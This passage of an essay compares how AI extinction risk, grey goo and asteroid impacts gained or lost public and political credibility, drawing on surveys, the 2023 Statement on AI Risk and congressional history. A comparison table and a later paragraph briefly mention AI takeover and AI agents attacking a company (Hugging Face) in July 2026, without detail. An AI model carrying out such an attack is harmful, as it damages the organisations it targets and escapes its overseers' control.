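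The Center for AI Safety published the sentence on 30 May, and it compared AI only with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the centre, its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued from both comparisons, calling for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed and pointing out that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19.

People who worked on the other dangers also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They include Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his research on nuclear winter; Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner; Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations; and Rusty Schweickart, an Apollo astronaut who has campaigned for defences against asteroids. They evidently did not feel that AI was intruding on their subject, though the list does not record how many of their colleagues refused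 to sign.

The comparison appeared in headlines, including CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*. The article noted that the statement did not explain how AI would become such a threat, which left reporters little to quote except the comparison and the signatories' names. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities.

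The tone may have changed in those two months more because of who signed the statement than because it compared AI with more familiar dangers. The laughter had followed a question about Yudkowsky, who expected everyone to die, while the sober reply concerned a statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed.

### What the public thought of it

Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after its release. The respondents came from Prolific, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how a sample matching the US population in age, education, party and other characteristics would have answered. They asked each respondent, in random order, whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it.

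| | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with the statement | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose the statement | 58% | 18% | 22% |

Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, but the researchers estimated that a majority in every age group supported the statement. They warned that people who supported the statement might not support a particular law. Support also did not require much fear, since most people still worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one from the think tank's April survey, and 50 percent would mean no difference.

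In the think tank's follow-up survey, 342 people disagreed with the statement and explained why. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, which 36 percent of them gave. Another 23 percent wrote that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent wrote that it was not a threat yet. Only 3 percent, about ten people, mentioned science fiction.

This counts against the view that ridicule is AI safety's main problem with the public. Many people objected specifically that AI was less serious than nuclear war or a pandemic, so grouping it with dangers that people already took seriously had raised the standard it had to meet. Some of them might have agreed with the sentence if it had called AI a priority alongside asteroids. However, people may not know or admit their real reasons, and some of those who simply denied that AI could cause extinction may have found the idea silly.

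### Why climate change was missing

The statement's most obvious omission was climate change. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, supporters argued over whether leaving it out was wise (*Statement on AI Extinction*).

Those who approved thought that many potential signatories would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. One person expected attacks from both American parties, because the left might conclude that the signatories cared too little about the climate, and the right that AI was another fake crisis. Another reason was that an AI disaster might come suddenly and from a few laboratories, which makes it more like a lethal virus or a nuclear exchange than like decades of emissions from almost everybody.

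Another commenter was surprised that the statement left out climate change, because governments have done more about it than about any other major danger. On this view, asking them to treat AI like pandemics is asking them to neglect it. Someone else proposed the ozone layer as a comparison, since countries did protect it, but someone replied that the solution had been easy and the comparison would make AI look easy too. Other critics thought that omitting climate change, the danger many people fear most, made the statement seem right-wing and put readers on the defensive.

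The follow-up survey gives the critics some support. People often cited climate change as a more important problem, and 43 percent of younger respondents objected that other problems came first, compared with 28 percent of older ones. But these people might have objected just as strongly to a sentence that ranked AI with climate change. Nobody has compared the two versions, so both camps are guessing. Leaving out climate change did avoid tying AI to the most partisan scientific issue in America. Three years later, the president linked the two by calling both hoaxes.

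### How nanotechnologists disowned grey goo

Grey goo shows how an exotic extinction risk can drop out of serious discussion. Drexler described it in 1986 because he feared that people would be too excited by the promise of nanotechnology to consider its dangers. By 2003 the US government was about to spend billions of dollars on nanotechnology, Michael Crichton had published a thriller about deadly nanomachines, and Prince Charles had begun asking questions.

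Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had become interested in nanotechnology through Drexler's book, thought the fear threatened public support for research. He also thought assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, were impossible because they would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them.

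In the exchange that Baum introduced, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes in living cells already position molecules without them, and that a factory could do so with small conveyors and robot arms. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon, and that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Neither convinced the other, and Drexler predicted that trying to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility" would end in a backlash against researchers.

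The industry had meanwhile lobbied Congress. A draft of the nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether Drexler's "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final version, which became law in December 2003, required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed, according to The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler. The group's president mocked Drexler's supporters as "denizens of their mom's basements". The magazine thought this ungrateful, since Drexler's grand vision had first interested politicians in nanotechnology.

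Drexler himself played down grey goo in June 2004. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that desktop factories that could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of replicators, so nobody had a reason to do the hard work of building anything like grey goo. The title of the publisher's announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), slightly overstated his position, because he still thought runaway replicators were physically possible. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from deliberate uses of nanotechnology, such as building weapons. He also regretted the name, and thought the scenario would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

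A month later, a working group that the British government had commissioned from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It was more concerned that ordinary nanoparticles might be toxic. One of its members complained in Physics World that hardly a week went by without another scare story. Prince Charles wrote that he did not believe in "grey goo" and had never used the expression.

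The scare stories seem to have done little harm to nanotechnology. In a survey for the working group, only 29 percent of Britons had heard of it. Of the 19 percent who could say roughly what it was, 68 percent expected it to improve life and 4 percent expected it to make life worse. American federal spending on the field kept rising. The association instead hurt Drexler and his allies, who lost a study that might have tested their ideas. Neither the public backlash that Smalley and the trade group were guarding against nor the one Drexler had predicted ever came.

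### How asteroids stopped being funny

Astronomers who worried about asteroids met the same kind of laughter. Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks* reproduces a 1994 text in which a group of them wrote that anyone asking governments for money would have to overcome the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who later managed NASA's asteroid-tracking office, recalled people laughing and asking "when was the last time?", according to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013).

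The astronomers could answer with arithmetic. An asteroid more than 1.5 kilometres across has a chance of about one in several hundred thousand of hitting the Earth in any year, and might kill a quarter of humanity. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* reports that the average death toll per year is therefore similar to that of floods or earthquakes. With six billion people alive and one such impact every 500,000 years, for example, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, also compared impacts with other natural disasters and reported early studies of public perception. (Slovic is the psychologist who mapped dread and unfamiliarity.)

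People worried about asteroid impacts also asked for something modest, a search for large asteroids that would calculate their orbits. The plan was called Spaceguard, a name taken from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described a version with six telescopes around the world that would find more than 95 percent of the dangerous objects within 30 years, for $300 million. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand, low enough to leave time for the search.

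In July 1994, a comet's collision with Jupiter demonstrated the danger of impacts. Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy had discovered the comet in March 1993, after Jupiter's gravity had torn it into pieces, and calculations showed when the pieces would hit the planet, according to NASA. Telescopes were ready, and millions of people saw pictures of the explosions, the largest of which released about 600 times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. Yeomans thought people had dismissed the danger simply because they had not seen it.

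That July, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search. Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress* credits the comet with lasting political influence. But funding came slowly. A year after the impacts, David Morrison of NASA guessed that the search effort was about half what it had been. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Impact on Jupiter Has Few Reverberations*, that he had noticed "a change in public consciousness" but no large change in Congress.

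In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within ten years. *Shoemaker-Levy 9* connects the wider search with two films released that year, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. That spring, a false alarm about a real asteroid, 1997 XF11, also prompted the planetary scientist Clark Chapman to write a case study (Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*). The films and the false alarm came too close together for anyone to say which mattered more. A later U.S. House of Representatives record shows that the survey had by then found more than 600 of the large objects. NASA reached its goal a few years late.

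A text published by SpaceRef argued that, besides finding asteroids, the world needed a proven way to deflect them and a standing process for deciding when to act. NASA tested deflection in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos was no threat to the Earth. The collision shortened its orbit by about 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. This demonstration came 28 years after the comet, even though asteroid defence had no organised opposition.

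### Why one fear became respectable

Grey goo and asteroids appeared in the same books and both inspired bad thrillers, so neither the dangers they were grouped with nor their links with science fiction can explain why they fared so differently.

| | Grey goo | Asteroid impact | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What specialists think | Nobody has a reason to build it | It will happen again, at a roughly known rate | They are divided |
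| What people have seen | Nothing | A comet hitting Jupiter | AI agents attacking a company in July 2026 |
| First request to governments | A feasibility study | A search with telescopes | Anything from safety tests to a worldwide halt |
| Who would lose from action | Nanotechnology researchers and firms | Hardly anyone | AI companies, and countries afraid of falling behind |

Specialists' opinions probably made the most difference. Astronomers could point to craters and estimate how often impacts happen, while Drexler himself decided that his swarms were unnecessary. But evidence alone did not win funding for asteroid work. The geological case was already strong when people were still laughing at the idea. Astronomers learned little from the comet about the odds of an impact on Earth, but it gave everyone else something to picture. Politicians could then agree easily because the work was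 cheap and nobody opposed it.

AI resembles asteroids in that a real event, the attack on Hugging Face, made later dangers seem less like fiction to people in focus groups. However, the attack resembled an AI takeover much less than the comet's impact on Jupiter resembled an impact on the Earth. As with nanotechnology, an industry stands to lose money if officials take the worst scenario seriously. But nanotechnology companies wanted nothing to do with Drexler, while the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

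### The damage from bad company

A critic can argue that the same sort of people who now warn about AI once worried about grey goo and black holes, neither of which happened, so there is no need to listen to them now. This is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing else. It is weaker given that physicists rejected the fears about black holes from colliders and Drexler withdrew his own about grey goo, while AI researchers have done nothing similar about AI. The old lists of extinction risks also include asteroids, and the people who warned about those were right about the danger.

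Ridicule of AI risk does not depend on the lists of exotic dangers either. The question that made Jean-Pierre laugh mentioned only AI. Films about killer robots are much more famous than Bostrom's catalogue, and AI would probably have attracted jokes about *The Terminator* even if no philosopher had ever listed it alongside the idea that we live in a simulation.

The insulting labels are mostly about the people who warn, not the other dangers they warn about. "Doomer", an older word for people who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilisation, suggests that their pessimism is a personality trait. Three days after the statement, *The Atlantic* published an article headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the same month that concern about AI risk had become a cult.

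The "TESCREAL" charge is more elaborate. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the word from the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements overlap in membership, descend partly from eugenics, and share a vision of a technological utopia that motivates both the people building powerful AI and the people who fear it. Many of the historical links are real. Bostrom was a prominent transhumanist, and his catalogue describes the loss of a "posthuman" future as a kind of existential disaster. But the argument about AI does not depend on that history, because a person can reject all seven movements and still doubt that anyone could control a machine much more capable than people.

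All three labels spread widely after the statement had grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so that grouping did not protect anybody from them. The labels seem unlikely to have hurt AI safety much with the general public. In a 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, fewer than 3 percent of Americans could show that they knew what effective altruism was, and presumably fewer still have heard of TESCREAL.

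### What the list provided

The strongest argument for grouping is that it helped work on AI risk find a place in a university. Few universities in 2005 would have opened a centre on the danger of superintelligent machines, but Oxford accepted one on the future of humanity, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been working on AI alone since the early 2000s, was never part of a university. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom had a doctorate and academic publications, while Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had not attended high school or college. But the Oxford centre's broader subject also gave the university a reason to accept it that didn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

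Researchers on different dangers could use the same tools. Ord and colleagues, who worked at Bostrom's institute, developed their formula for flawed safety arguments with the collider in mind, but it also applies to any AI company's claim that the chance of disaster is tiny. Drexler later joined the institute and wrote about how to get the benefits of advanced AI without building a single all-powerful agent. He had earlier made a similar argument for factories without replicators.

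Sharing funders with pandemic preparedness both helped and hurt AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, paid for work in both fields, which let AI safety groups grow long before the public had heard of them. In 2023 *Politico* reported that the foundation was also funding the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and government agencies, and critics treated this as evidence of a billionaire's network. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had financed both fields from one fund. When his company collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud, groups in both lost money and had to explain their ties to him.

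The 2022 law is the best example of AI getting government attention as part of a list of risks. Congress passed it in a large defence bill, just after ChatGPT appeared and before the chief executives' extinction warning. The resulting assessment, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, considered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Officials who would have been embarrassed to commission a report on killer robots could commission one on catastrophes in general. There is no way to know whether Congress would have asked about AI separately, but grouping it with stranger-sounding risks did not prevent Congress from asking.

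### Different audiences

The closest thing to a test of how the public reacts to this grouping is an unplanned comparison between two YouGov surveys of Americans in April 2023. Both found the same level of concern about extinction from AI, although only the second listed AI with asteroids and an alien invasion. If being on that list made people take AI much less seriously, concern should have fallen. But YouGov also changed other things between the surveys, which could have hidden a small effect.

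A psychological experiment suggests why being grouped with a silly-sounding danger might not hurt AI safety. In 1992 Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reported that Germans who had just been thinking about politicians in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but trusted other individual politicians more because they looked better by comparison. Grey goo may likewise make "existential risk" sound sillier as a subject while making AI risk seem more sensible. If so, the association would hurt research centres with "existential risk" in their names more than a campaign that talks only about AI.

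Scientists risk more than poll respondents do by saying that AI might end humanity. A voter can tell YouGov so anonymously, whereas a young researcher who says it may worry about jobs and grants. Krueger asked in April 2023 why more experts were not speaking up, and according to the text published with the May statement, it could be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hundreds of specialists then signed the statement together. Embarrassment may have kept some of them quiet before, since few could have changed their minds in those weeks, but they may instead have lacked a sentence they could all accept. Nanotechnology offers clearer evidence that scientists try to distance their field from strange-sounding ideas. Smalley attacked grey goo in public partly to protect research funding, when few members of the public had any opinion about it.

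Officials seem to respond both to the dangers AI is grouped with and to who is in power. Within six months of the statement, Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes, and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The new names associate AI with terrorism and industrial policy, which most officials take seriously. The governments may have chosen them to escape the association with doom, but both governments had also changed, and the new ministers wanted investment.

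### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied which other risks are listed with AI while keeping the rest of the message the same. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could randomly show people one of four versions of the 2023 statement: AI alone, AI with pandemics and nuclear war, AI with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, or AI with asteroids, grey goo and black holes from colliders. They would need about 1,540 people in each group, or roughly 6,200 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 59 to 54 percent.

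The researchers would need to word the statement carefully, because changing the risks listed beside AI also changes the claim. A person may agree that AI deserves as much attention as asteroids because they think neither deserves much. The researchers could avoid this by using the list to describe the source of the warning instead. All participants would read the same warning about AI from a research centre, but some would be told that the centre also studies pandemics and nuclear war, and others that it also studies grey goo and colliders. Participants would then estimate the danger from AI, rate the centre's competence and honesty, and decide whether to give part of their payment to its work. If the strange list lowered the centre's ratings but not the estimates of danger, the harm would be to the centre's reputation.

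A study of the public would miss the people who are probably most influenced by seeing AI safety grouped with strange-sounding dangers. Researchers could run the same test with legislative staff deciding which briefing to recommend to their boss, or with scientists scoring a grant proposal. They should also ask participants to predict how their colleagues would react, because someone who privately takes the warning seriously may still turn it down if they expect everyone else to laugh.
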